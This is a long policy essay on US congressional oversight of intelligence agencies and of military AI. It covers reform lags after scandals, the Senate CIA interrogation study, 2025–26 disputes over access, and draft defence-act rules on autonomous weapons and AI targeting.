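A plan drafted in advance can make reform much faster. Senator Mike Mansfield had proposed a permanent intelligence committee in 1953, so the idea was already available when Hersh's article appeared. The Pentagon's quarterly cyber briefings likewise copied an existing rule. The Senate made its 2004 changes less than three months after the 9/11 Commission recommended them.

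But a plan can also fail because it is too ambitious. In the late 1970s reformers wrote an "intelligence charter" of more than 270 pages to govern all the agencies. The agencies' leaders lobbied against it, and Congress passed only the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980, which was two and a half pages long.

How much a reform demands of the executive may therefore explain its speed better than the size of the scandal. The three fastest responses in the record took three, seven and ten months, and mainly required the executive to sign something or tell Congress something. Putting wiretaps under a court took 46 months, and tightening the rules on presidential findings took 57. The drone rule doesn't fit this pattern, because it required only a notice but took eleven years. The intelligence committees were already hearing about the CIA's strikes, and the armed services committees tended to trust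 the military, so few members had a strong reason to hurry.

### Scandals that led to nothing

The median of 17 months covers only exposures that Congress acted on. The Bay of Pigs is the obvious example of one it leaves out, a public disaster that embarrassed a new president but led to no law or committee.

In early 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* revealed that the CIA had secretly funded the National Student Association, an American student group, for years. The revelation caused a scandal at home, during the Vietnam War and amid growing distrust of the government. President Lyndon Johnson stopped covert funding of such groups, but Congress passed no law. Loch Johnson argues that the response was weak because the issue seemed narrow. He may be right, but it is easier to call an issue narrow after no law has followed. The president's decision probably also reduced pressure for a law by removing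 the immediate grievance.

In 2014 the CIA admitted that it had improperly entered a computer network used by the Senate intelligence committee, which was investigating the agency's treatment of prisoners. Langston recounts that Senator John McCain called this "in some ways" worse than criminal. No major oversight reform followed. Johnson suggests that legislators defended their own powers in the Iran-Contra affair, but the 2014 case suggests that they don't do so reliably, even when an agency interferes with their own work.

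*Scandal Potential* (2021) argues that well-supported allegations can fail to become scandals when political conditions and the news favour the president, and that a scandal can break out on thin evidence when they do not. The same facts might therefore lead to an inquiry in one year but not in another.

Counting even four failures raises the median time from exposure to reform from 17 months to 31. This assumes that the Bay of Pigs, the student association, the Senate computers and Britain's secret Zircon satellite all went unanswered for longer than any exposure in the first table. With nine such failures, the median could not be calculated, because half the exposures would never have led to reform. Nobody has a full list of failed scandals, so the true median is unknown.

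Recent cases are also hard to judge because reform may still come. The *Washington Post* reported the second strike on the boat survivors in November 2025, and a year later Congress had not made a lasting rule in response. The median wait is 17 months, so it is too early to call that a failure.

The nine cases also come from one country, and several involve the same committees, laws and people. Born and Wetzling, two scholars of intelligence oversight, date the start of parliamentary oversight of the secret services to 1953 in the Netherlands and 1956 in Germany, about twenty years before the Senate set up its committee. Oversight evidently does not always follow the American sequence of long secrecy, scandal and reform.

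The British and German laws passed in response to court rulings came 11 months after the Malone judgment in Strasbourg and 10 months after the German judgment on foreign surveillance. These lags look short because they are counted from the rulings. The German reform came 93 months after Snowden's first disclosures.

The largest gap in the evidence is that the table omits secret activities that were never exposed. These have no disclosure lag, and the deployment lag is still growing for any that Congress has not regulated. If Congress quietly regulated some of them, exposure matters less than the table suggests. If it regulated none, the typical deployment lag is longer than any average of the known cases. The table shows how long Congress took when it acted, but not how often secret activities are exposed or how often exposure leads to reform.

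## Why does oversight weaken once it exists?

By June 2006, six months after the *New York Times* exposed warrantless surveillance, the Senate Judiciary Committee had held several public hearings on it, but the Senate intelligence committee had held none, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence is Broken*. The Senate had created the intelligence committee thirty years earlier because its predecessors asked too few questions.

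At least seven things weaken oversight once the scandal behind it has faded:

1. The work wins legislators few votes.
2. Members and staff lack expertise, and members often leave as they acquire it.
3. Many committees share the subject, so none controls it.
4. The executive tells fewer people, on terms that stop them from acting.
5. The executive moves an activity to an agency or legal heading with lighter duties.
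6. Overseers come to sympathise with the agency they watch.
7. Members protect a president of their own party.

### Work that wins no votes

Amy Zegart wrote in an article for the Hoover Institution that she and Julie Quinn found that Congress oversees intelligence far less than other policy fields. In a related essay, Zegart counted the hearings of fifteen committees in five sample years between 1985 and 2005. The intelligence committees ranked at the bottom in every year but one. In 2005 the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings, including closed ones, while Foreign Affairs held 104. The Senate intelligence committee considered an average of six bills a year over those two decades, compared with 118 for Foreign Relations and 241 for Commerce.

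Zegart attributes weak oversight to electoral incentives. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told her that nobody "ever gets a bridge built" by serving on an intelligence committee. Senators from Iowa learn about farming because farmers there vote, organise and supply them with information, but no state has a comparable bloc of voters who care about intelligence. Only 4 per cent of the interest groups in a 2008 directory dealt with foreign policy of any kind. Even the companies that build spy satellites can't campaign openly for them the way makers of fighter planes can.

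Her counts measure activity rather than influence. The intelligence committees would be expected to handle fewer bills than Commerce because they oversee only a few agencies and put much of their legislative work into one yearly bill. The gap in hearings is harder to explain.

Zegart also found that powerful legislators had lost interest in the work. The share of the Senate committee's members who also held top posts in the chamber fell from 73 per cent in 1987 to 33 per cent in 2007. But the share was 35 per cent in 1977, and the 1987 figure may have been unusually high because the Iran-Contra affair dominated the news that year.

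### Members who leave as they learn

Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate intelligence committee, said that learning the basics took up half of a member's eight-year term. The Senate dropped its term limit in 2004, but the House kept one. Between 1975 and 2008, 32 per cent of House Armed Services Committee members served ten years or longer, compared with 5 per cent of House intelligence committee members. In one Congress in the 1990s, eleven of the House intelligence committee's nineteen members were new.

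Zegart suspects that the limits lasted because they let members soon move to committees that did more for their districts. She points out that Congress never imposed such limits on the armed services committees, whose members could just as easily grow too close to the Pentagon. But senators said in 1976 that they feared capture, so her argument better explains why the limits lasted than why they were adopted.

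Experienced aides could have made up for some of this turnover. But the Senate intelligence committee had 34 full-time staff in 2007, six fewer than in 1977, while the staff of Senate Armed Services grew by 59 per cent. In 2010 Congress reaffirmed that its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, could examine intelligence agencies, but let the director of national intelligence write the rules for access. The Congressional Research Service notes that the director's 2011 cooperation policy exempted "intelligence capabilities and activities," a category that covers most of what an auditor would want to see.

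### Many committees, little control

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional." It said the committees lacked the "power, influence and sustained capability" to do the job, as the broadcaster Holman reported. Porter Goss, a former CIA officer who chaired the House intelligence committee, disagreed, and within two months he was running the CIA.

The commission's main concern was that the intelligence committees approve programmes but don't control their funding. Lee Hamilton, its vice chair, had led the House committee in the 1980s and said that agencies "frequently, continually bypassed" it by going straight to the appropriators. The appropriators had little time to look closely. In 2009 each professional aide on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee was responsible for about $91 billion of spending. Senator Kit Bond said the subcommittee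 usually got through the whole intelligence bill in about twenty minutes.

About three-quarters of senators voted against giving the intelligence committee power over appropriations. All but one of the appropriators voted no, and the exception, Mike DeWine, also sat on the intelligence committee. The Senate agreed to create an appropriations subcommittee for intelligence, but by 2011 the subcommittee had never met. These votes fit well with Zegart's interpretation that members were guarding their own power.

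Shared jurisdiction can make public hearings more likely. If the intelligence committee had been the only one responsible for surveillance in 2006, there might have been none. But shared jurisdiction also burdens the agencies. In 2009 the Department of Homeland Security gave 2,058 briefings to Congress and spent 66 work-years answering its questions.

Because approving and paying were separate steps, Congress could also manage without the intelligence committees' yearly bill. Fiscal year 2006 was the first since 1978 to end without an intelligence authorisation act, according to a Senate report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. No such act became law for the next three fiscal years either. President Bush vetoed the 2008 bill because it would have restricted CIA interrogators to the methods in the army's manual. The act for fiscal year 2010 became law in October 2010, a week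 after that year had ended.

The law requires Congress to specifically authorise intelligence spending, but appropriators kept the agencies funded throughout by adding a sentence to the defence spending bill that deemed the spending authorised. Bush's veto therefore left the agencies' funding intact, but the committees lost their usual means of passing new rules. Congress later fell behind again and passed the intelligence authorisation acts for 2018, 2019 and 2020 together in December 2019.

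### Smaller circles

The few legislators who heard about warrantless surveillance after 2001 could not consult aides or colleagues. The CIA was similarly secretive about its interrogation of terrorism suspects. In August 2002, it began subjecting a prisoner to waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning. It first described its methods to the leaders of the two intelligence committees the next month. Graham, then chair of the Senate committee, asked for more information. The CIA did not reply, and its staff noted in internal messages that he would leave the committee in January.

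The other members of the Senate committee were not told about the CIA's detention programme until 6 September 2006, the day President Bush told the public. By then the CIA had taken custody of 117 of the programme's 119 known prisoners.

Members who were left out resented this. In 2006 two House members, the Republican Jeff Flake and the Democrat Adam Schiff, proposed a bill to widen access to intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *House Bill Would Open Up Intelligence Oversight* quotes Schiff's complaint that overseers should not have to learn about secret programmes from "the morning paper." Congress later tried to curb Gang of Eight briefings in the 2010 authorisation act, and the Obama administration threatened a veto. The compromise lets the president keep the details from most members, but they must receive a general description and learn that a restricted briefing has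 taken place.

### A different legal heading

The executive can also change which rules apply to an operation. Navy commandos carried out the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, but President Obama put it under the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, as a covert action, so the stricter rules applied.

More often, activities have moved to where oversight is weaker. Reagan's White House ran the contra supply operation from the National Security Council staff, which the committees did not oversee as they did the CIA. Obama shifted drone strikes to the military, which left congressional aides with fewer strikes to review. A 2018 law let commanders conduct cyber operations without a presidential finding.

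These moves can have honest reasons. For example, commanders said the old rules made cyber operations too slow. Whatever the reason, the intelligence committees no longer see the activity.

### Friends of the agency

In March 2007 the CIA held a lunch for Senator Pat Roberts and gave him its medal for outsiders who have helped the agency. Roberts had chaired the Senate intelligence committee during the first year without an authorisation act and had resisted a full inquiry into warrantless surveillance. The CIA called his leadership "exemplary" and was plainly content with it, though the award doesn't prove that he went easy on the agency.

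Part of this sympathy comes from the job itself. In 1996 the House committee wrote that intelligence had "no natural advocates in the public at large" and could look for support only to the executive and its overseers in Congress. A member who accepts that role has to defend the agency's budget while also questioning its conduct. The Nation's *Chill on the Hill* recorded a complaint about "coziness" between members and the agencies, and about colleagues who wanted no public meetings at all. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had far more power, yet it had been just as close to the agency it oversaw.

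### Party loyalty

Zegart argued in 2011 that party mattered less than most people thought. Oversight had been weak under both parties, and for twenty years intelligence committee members had been more moderate than their party colleagues.

Later events have weakened her case. In 2017 both intelligence committees investigated Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. On the House committee, Republicans and Democrats published rival memos about the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump adviser, and in March 2018 the Republican majority ended the inquiry over Democratic objections. The Senate committee kept working until 2020 and published five volumes, mostly with support from both parties.

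The Senate committee's near-equal party balance probably helped, but no such rule can stop party leaders from removing their own chair. In January 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson removed Mike Turner, a Republican who had often worked with Democrats, as chair of the House committee. Turner said Johnson had cited concerns from Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida, but Johnson said the decision was his own.

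### The interrogation study

The Senate intelligence committee's most ambitious investigation, into CIA detention and interrogation, began after the *New York Times* reported in December 2007 that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The CIA offered the committee its written cables about the sessions instead. Two aides spent months reading them and found treatment much harsher than the CIA had described. On 5 March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to study the whole programme.

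The CIA would not send its files to the Senate. It set up an office in Virginia with a separate computer network for the committee's aides, and hired contractors to read every document before the aides could. Over the next few years it provided more than six million pages. The study cost about $40 million, but Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, said the CIA had incurred most of this because of its own demands.

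Republicans withdrew from the study within months. The attorney general had widened a criminal inquiry into the interrogations, so CIA officers had good reason not to talk to Senate aides. The aides relied on documents and earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general. Critics later faulted the study for its lack of new interviews. The criticism had some merit, because interviews might have explained why officers acted as they did. The documents were better evidence of whether the CIA had told Congress the truth, since aides could compare its statements with its own cables.

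In December 2012 the committee approved a report of more than 6,000 pages by 9 votes to 6, with one Republican in favour. The CIA disputed many of the findings. But the aides had found on their network an internal CIA review prepared for Panetta when he was director. Feinstein said it agreed with some of the findings the agency was now disputing. The aides took a printout of part of the review to the committee's safe in the Senate, which the CIA considered a breach of the rules for the Virginia office. Feinstein defended the move, pointing out that the agency had destroyed evidence before and had removed hundreds of documents from the network in 2010.

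In January 2014 John Brennan, the CIA's director, told Feinstein that his staff had searched the committee's side of the network to learn how the aides had obtained the review. The agency's acting general counsel, whose name appeared more than 1,600 times in the study, reported the aides to the Justice Department for possible crimes. Feinstein first complained in private letters. On 11 March she said on the Senate floor that the CIA might have violated the Constitution, and Brennan publicly denied that the agency had hacked the Senate.

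That July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and that the report to the Justice Department was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side, and a review board that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment.

The committee had meanwhile voted 11 to 3 to publish the summary. It spent eight months arguing with the CIA and the White House over what to black out, and had to finish before Republicans took over the Senate in January. On 9 December 2014 it released about 500 pages, in which it concluded that the CIA had wrongly held at least 26 people, that the agency's harsh methods were ineffective at getting intelligence, and that it had misled the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. The CIA admitted serious failings but maintained that the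 programme had produced useful intelligence.

The full study, which had grown to more than 6,700 pages, is still secret. Richard Burr, the committee's next chair, asked the executive branch to return its copies, and in 2017 the Trump administration began returning them. One copy remains among Obama's presidential papers.

No committee since the Church inquiry had gone so far in checking an agency against its own records. Obama had ended the programme in January 2009, before the study began, so the study could not have stopped it. But in November 2015 Congress used the defence authorisation act to restrict interrogators to the methods in the army's manual, a rule Bush had vetoed in 2008, and a future president would need Congress to repeal it.

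### The case for quiet oversight

The intelligence committees hold most of their hearings in closed session, according to an open Senate Intelligence Committee hearing, *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence Activities* (2007). Outsiders may therefore see the failures and miss much of the useful work. Zegart acknowledges that an official may drop a bad plan because he would hate to defend it before a committee. This leaves no trace, so "from the outside, it looks like no oversight at all."

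Some quiet successes do become public. A Senate aide told Zegart in 2009 that the intelligence committee had objected to three satellite programmes over five years, and that two had since been cancelled. The aide added that they had lasted longer than they should have, but cancelling them probably saved a great deal of money.

Overseers can also gain access by being discreet. No statute required the CIA to show aides its drone videos every month, and it would probably have stopped if the aides had been describing each one to reporters. A chair who publishes too freely risks getting only what the law requires. This is a serious argument for closed sessions, but it doesn't justify staying silent indefinitely. The leaders who heard about interrogation in 2002 mostly kept quiet, yet the CIA didn't tell their colleagues for four years, and Feinstein got more from her speech than from her private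 letters.

Nobody knows how often private objections work. Secret files tend to become public after something has gone wrong, so the known cases probably make private oversight look worse than it is.

### Access in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, after American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, someone leaked an early assessment that the damage was less than President Trump had claimed. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the White House then planned to share less classified information with Congress. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked what Trump was hiding. Speaker Johnson blamed Democrats for the leak, according to Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025), although nobody had publicly shown who was responsible.

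The parties also disagreed about who should hear of military action in advance. Republican leaders knew about the Iran strikes beforehand, but Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, said they did not. In October 2025 the administration briefed a group of Republican senators on its legal case for attacking suspected drug boats and left out the Democrats. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the administration told Congress only after the operation had begun. Trump said Congress tended to leak.

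The law gives the executive a lot of room. The War Powers Resolution requires presidents to consult Congress before hostilities "in every possible instance," but it doesn't specify which members or how early. Its firm 48-hour deadline applies only to a report afterwards. The need for surprise was a good reason to tell very few people about the Maduro raid, but it doesn't explain telling one party and not the other.

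Informal contact has become harder too. On 15 October 2025 the Department of War (2025), as the administration calls the Defense Department, ordered nearly all its staff to get approval from its legislative affairs office before any official contact with Congress, including required reports and answers to legislators' questions. The department also demanded a list of every office that had given members of Congress access to restricted programmes. Military branches had previously managed their own contacts, according to Newsday, and a Pentagon spokesman called the change a "pragmatic step" towards accurate and prompt answers.

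Under the order, an officer who might once have answered an aide's question over the phone now needs permission. Such conversations make up much of the unseen oversight that defenders of the system value. A department that large has reason to coordinate what it says, and the order exempts the inspector general and does not change whistleblowers' legal rights. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on Senate Armed Services, criticised the order in a statement to CBS News.

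The Senate also lost some of its leverage over appointments. After Tulsi Gabbard resigned as director of national intelligence in 2026, Trump made Bill Pulte the acting director, which needed no Senate vote. Trump's nominee for the permanent post, Jay Clayton, was due to testify on 17 June, but Trump told him not to appear and the hearing never happened (Roll Call, *An empty committee room defines Senate-White House relations*, 2026). Himes and Warner warned Pulte not to use a temporary job to make lasting changes to the staff (DiMolfetta, *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes*, 2026).

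Pulte made the cuts anyway. On 28 July, the day the Senate confirmed Clayton by 51 votes to 47, Pulte announced another round of dismissals and put the total reduction at about 30 per cent, according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026). In The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*, a writer who had helped draft the 2004 law creating the director's office called Congress "AWOL." The writer thought the office was bloated and needed cuts, but objected to an unconfirmed loyalist making them.

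Democrats will run the committees from January. On 9 November the White House counsel warned Robert Garcia, who is due to chair the House oversight committee, that the committee's planned investigations "may cross the line into blatant criminality." Two days later a federal prosecutor in Texas began sending Garcia and four Democratic senators demands to preserve documents. The law professor Vladeck (2026), in *264. Congressional Oversight Isn’t a Crime*, called the threats empty and offensive. He is probably right about the law, since the Constitution protects members from prosecution for their legislative work.

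Democrats also plan to investigate how the administration has treated the spy agencies. Himes sees evidence that analysts now hesitate to write about controversial subjects, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. If so, Congress cannot subpoena the missing assessments, because nobody wrote them.

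## What can Congress now see and stop of the military's AI?

In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer disclosed, in a sworn statement for a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI, that a version of its chatbot, Grok, had contributed to work in the Maven Smart System during the war with Iran. Maven is the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, and American forces had used it to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) lists other uses that became public in similar ways. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. In March a journalist's book revealed that Maven had played a part in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State.

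The committees may have heard about some of this in secret. But the main notice rules depend on the kind of operation or weapon, not on whether software helped choose the target.

### A rule the Pentagon wrote for itself

The most important rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023.

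Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that a person need not steer the weapon or approve each shot. A commander can assess the surroundings and decide to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

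Congress has used the last three defence authorisation acts to find out how the Pentagon applies the directive.

| Defence act for fiscal year | What the defence committees receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A briefing on any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days of the change |
| 2025 | A report on the lethal autonomous weapons approved and deployed, including any with a waiver | Every year until the end of 2029 |
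| 2026 | An unclassified written notice of each waiver, describing the weapon, the reason and the expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver |

These notices are better than most that Congress gets about secret operations, since the waiver notice has to give a reason and be unclassified, with any classified details in an annex. But all three arrive after the decision, and the Pentagon doesn't have to send a new notice if it extends a waiver beyond the period it first expected.

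A bigger weakness is that the duties depend on a document the Pentagon can rewrite. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. A week later the Arizona Democrat Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment.

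The 90 days ended on 3 September. Under the 2024 act, Hegseth can loosen the directive and then take up to a month to explain the change to the committees. A looser directive would also produce fewer waiver notices, because weapons that no longer require review would not need waivers.

Software such as Maven mostly falls outside these duties. It recommends targets and a person approves them, so it isn't an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon doesn't have to list it in the yearly report. In the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets, or about one every minute and a half. Many people can review targets at once, so this pace doesn't prove that anyone rushed, but a human's formal presence is little evidence of how carefully anyone looked. According to another Just Security article, people also routinely confuse "semi-autonomous," "operator-supervised"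 and "lethal autonomous" weapons. This matters when the label determines who is told about a system.

### What the older rules catch

Congress wrote its rules on covert action, lethal strikes, cyber operations and special access programmes without AI in mind. These rules still apply when an operation involves AI, but they were designed around operations or programmes.

| Existing rule | AI use it reaches | AI use it misses |
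|---|---|---|
| Presidential finding for covert action | Any system used in an operation whose sponsor the government means to hide | The same system used to collect or analyse intelligence |
| 48-hour notice of lethal and capture operations | A system that helps in a strike on a specific person outside a major war | Mass targeting of sites and equipment, as in Iran |
| 48-hour notice of sensitive cyber operations | An AI agent that carries out an attack rated at least medium risk | The search for software flaws beforehand |
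| 30-day wait for special access programmes | A new AI programme that the Pentagon restricts to people on a named list | A commercial model added to an existing system |

Even where one of these rules applies, the notice can omit the AI's role. A report that a strike killed a named man in Yemen could be complete without mentioning that a model had picked him out from phone records.

The intelligence agencies have even more discretion. The Pentagon's directive doesn't bind the CIA, and outside covert action, an agency could reasonably decide that a new model for sorting intercepted messages is an office tool not worth reporting, even though the model could be the most consequential change in how the agency chooses whom to watch.

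The thirty-day wait is the strongest of the four, but it applies only to new programmes, and AI is often added as an update to an existing one. A faster model added to Maven could therefore get little review.

### Who could check

The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to create a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, covering performance, testing, security and ethical principles. A team of its technology officials must finish the framework by June 2027 and assess the major systems by January 2028. Congress did not specify how well a model must perform. The team must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each main milestone, a requirement that Basumallik and colleagues think Congress should copy in other AI provisions.

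The timetable is slow, given that companies release new frontier models many times a year. The act also counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. The number of users is a convenient threshold, but it has little to do with how dangerous a system is. A model that fifty special operations analysts use to find people to kill would not have to be assessed by 2028, but one that drafts emails for thousands of clerks would.

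The same act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026 to prepare for much more advanced AI, but gave the committee no staff or money of its own. At the end of June there was no public sign that the committee existed, and the law doesn't require the Pentagon to say whether it does. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked Hegseth in March for a staff briefing on the plans. The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

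The Pentagon has few people of its own who might catch problems. In 2022 it gave one office the job of overseeing its responsible use of AI. By February 2026 that office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Government Accountability Office findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would also cut funding for its independent weapons testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

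Neither office works for Congress, but committees rely on both. An aide can find out whether a targeting model mistakes lorries for tanks only if somebody has tested it. Early in its development, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and in snow its accuracy dropped to 30 per cent. Those numbers are old and the software has surely improved, but a committee cannot get this kind of fact from a notice. The GAO report is a good sign because it shows that Congress's auditors can examine how the Pentagon governs AI, even though they have long struggled to get access to the intelligence agencies.

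### The Senate committee's draft

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its version of the 2027 defence act, which contains the most detailed rules on military AI that Congress has seriously considered. The rules come mainly from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and include large parts of another by Mark Kelly. The committee's Republican majority accepted them. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Kelly voted against the act as a whole, partly because of its $1.15 trillion price.

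Section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would put much of the Pentagon's directive into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer remove those parts without Congress. It would cover lethal autonomous weapons and AI that helps confirm a target or decide whether to attack it. That would include much of what Maven does, though probably not the earlier step of searching data for possible targets.

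The main requirements are:

- **Human judgment.** Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility," which means understanding what the system is doing, supervising it, and stepping in or stopping it.
- **Records.** The system must keep its target selection data, its decision logic and the operator's actions, in enough detail for a later review.
- **Testing.** The independent testing office must make sure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and look for behaviour nobody expected.
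- **Incidents.** A central repository, modelled on aviation safety reporting, must collect failures and near misses. It would include cases where a system chose the wrong target but nobody fired.
- **Bans.** The Pentagon could not use AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, for unlawful monitoring of people in the United States, or for lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

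The record-keeping rule would do the most for oversight. Aides who reviewed the CIA's drone strikes saw the video and intelligence the agency chose to show them. A log of what the software recommended and how long the operator took to agree would let a committee check the Pentagon's account against a record made at the time. But the draft gives Congress no right to see the logs or the incident repository. It provides for an annual report, until January 2037, on how the Pentagon is carrying out the section. Committees would have to ask for anything else, and could presumably subpoena it.

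Several of the requirements are weaker than they look. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a weapon only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design." A manufacturer could therefore design a weapon that nobody can recall and argue that the design made recall inappropriate. The draft also changes who approves autonomous weapons. Three officials now approve them at each stage. The draft would replace those officials with one under secretary, or anyone the defence secretary names instead, who would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar" variant.

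The full testing rules apply only to systems in the higher of two risk levels. A weapon is in that level if its failure could endanger people. Targeting software is in it if the software uses legally protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect the mission. Neither condition for targeting software refers to civilians, even though the software helps decide whom to bomb.

The broadest exemption, near the end of the section, is that nothing in it may prevent the rapid deployment of AI "in a national security crisis," a conflict or a war, which is when the military would most want to skip the rules. The same paragraph describes the section as temporary until the technology matures, but gives no expiry date. The draft already has separate exemptions for non-lethal cyber tools, several other categories, and cases like a ship defending itself against a hundred incoming drones,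 where there is a decent argument for flexibility.

The draft nuclear ban would turn a policy statement that Congress adopted in the 2025 defence act into a prohibition. Under that statement, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Even so, the ban would not stop the Pentagon from using AI to choose nuclear targets or to warn the president of incoming missiles.

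### The House text and the rival bills

The House version, passed in July on a largely party-line vote (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), has less strict AI provisions that leave more to the Pentagon. Section 1524, from the California Democrat Sara Jacobs, would give the department a year to update the directive and require the new version to address subjects including human responsibility, testing, traceability and human intervention. Another provision would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, said an earlier House draft failed to strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons.

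That criticism is fair about the level of detail, but the House text arguably has better coverage. It applies to AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, which plainly includes software that proposes a target at the start of the process. The Senate text would set stricter rules for fewer systems. Negotiators could combine the House's scope with the Senate's requirements, although the Pentagon would probably prefer looser rules for fewer systems.

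Senators also introduced several separate bills in May and June, and these contain most of the ideas that would have given Congress more leverage.

| Sponsor | Main approach | Provision worth noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Reed and Coons | Reviews and testing | Some systems could skip the reviews if Congress was notified and did not object |
| Kirsten Gillibrand | Oversight of high-risk uses | Congress would receive notice of certain high-consequence AI, with delays allowed for security |
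| Adam Schiff | A named commander for each attack or type of attack | Testing with civilians realistically present, and protection for whistleblowers |
| Elissa Slotkin | Three bans | The defence secretary could waive the ban on autonomous killing if the system erred no more than people do |
| Mark Kelly | Human control by design | Systems must keep records of targeting decisions |

The Reed-Coons provision is the only one in the table that would have given Congress a chance to object before the Pentagon used a weapon. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling, an objection probably could not have bound the Pentagon without a new law, but a defence secretary would have found it awkward to ignore. The committee's text omits both the exemption and the chance to object, though it does give operators a way to switch off a weapon. To stop a weapon itself, Congress would still have to pass a law or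 cut the funding.

The committee also didn't attach a penalty to section 1647. Elsewhere in the bill, it limits officials' travel until they meet particular goals, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Congress used the same method in December 2025 to demand the orders and video from the boat strikes, and got only some of what it wanted. Still, withholding travel money is easy and inconveniences the officials responsible.

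None of this is law yet. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging legislators to put such rules in the final act, and House and Senate negotiators had not finished by mid-November. Military spending for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October, isn't settled either. The Senate's defence spending bill was still a committee draft on 15 November.

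Meanwhile, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a new command Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The Senate's draft would create a similar command by statute. If the Pentagon's command is running before the act passes, Congress will again be writing rules for an organisation that already has established practices.

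### What a contract could do

For a short time, Anthropic had a kind of control over military AI that no congressional committee had. It wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Existing surveillance law only partly restricted such surveillance, and no statute prohibited such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 it rejected Anthropic's terms and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. It also signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

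On 26 March a federal judge issued an injunction against the designation. Such a ruling can protect a company from punishment, but it can't make the Pentagon accept the company's terms or include them in contracts with other suppliers.

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters can replace the government, but they never elected Anthropic, and an army can't rely on software whose maker might object halfway through a war. Tech Policy Press described similar fears about missile defence, where contractors that own a system and license it to the Pentagon might be able to shut it off. If legislators share that worry, the sensible response is to set the limits themselves. They had not done so, which left the limits to the contract.

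Trump's June memorandum told agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical AI systems without federal approval, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. They can grant waivers of up to a year, which they report to the president's science and national security advisers.

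The dispute did influence Congress, and it took only about four months. When Schiff introduced his bill, he referred to what "the past few months" had shown, Gizmodo reported, and the Senate committee's three bans include both uses Anthropic had objected to. But the committee's ban on domestic surveillance covers only what the law already forbids, so on that point the committee ended up close to the Pentagon's position that any lawful use should be allowed.

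The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 doesn't fill the gap either. It is voluntary and the executive runs it, so the president can change or drop it without asking Congress. It also gives congressional committees no right to find out whether companies have kept their promises.

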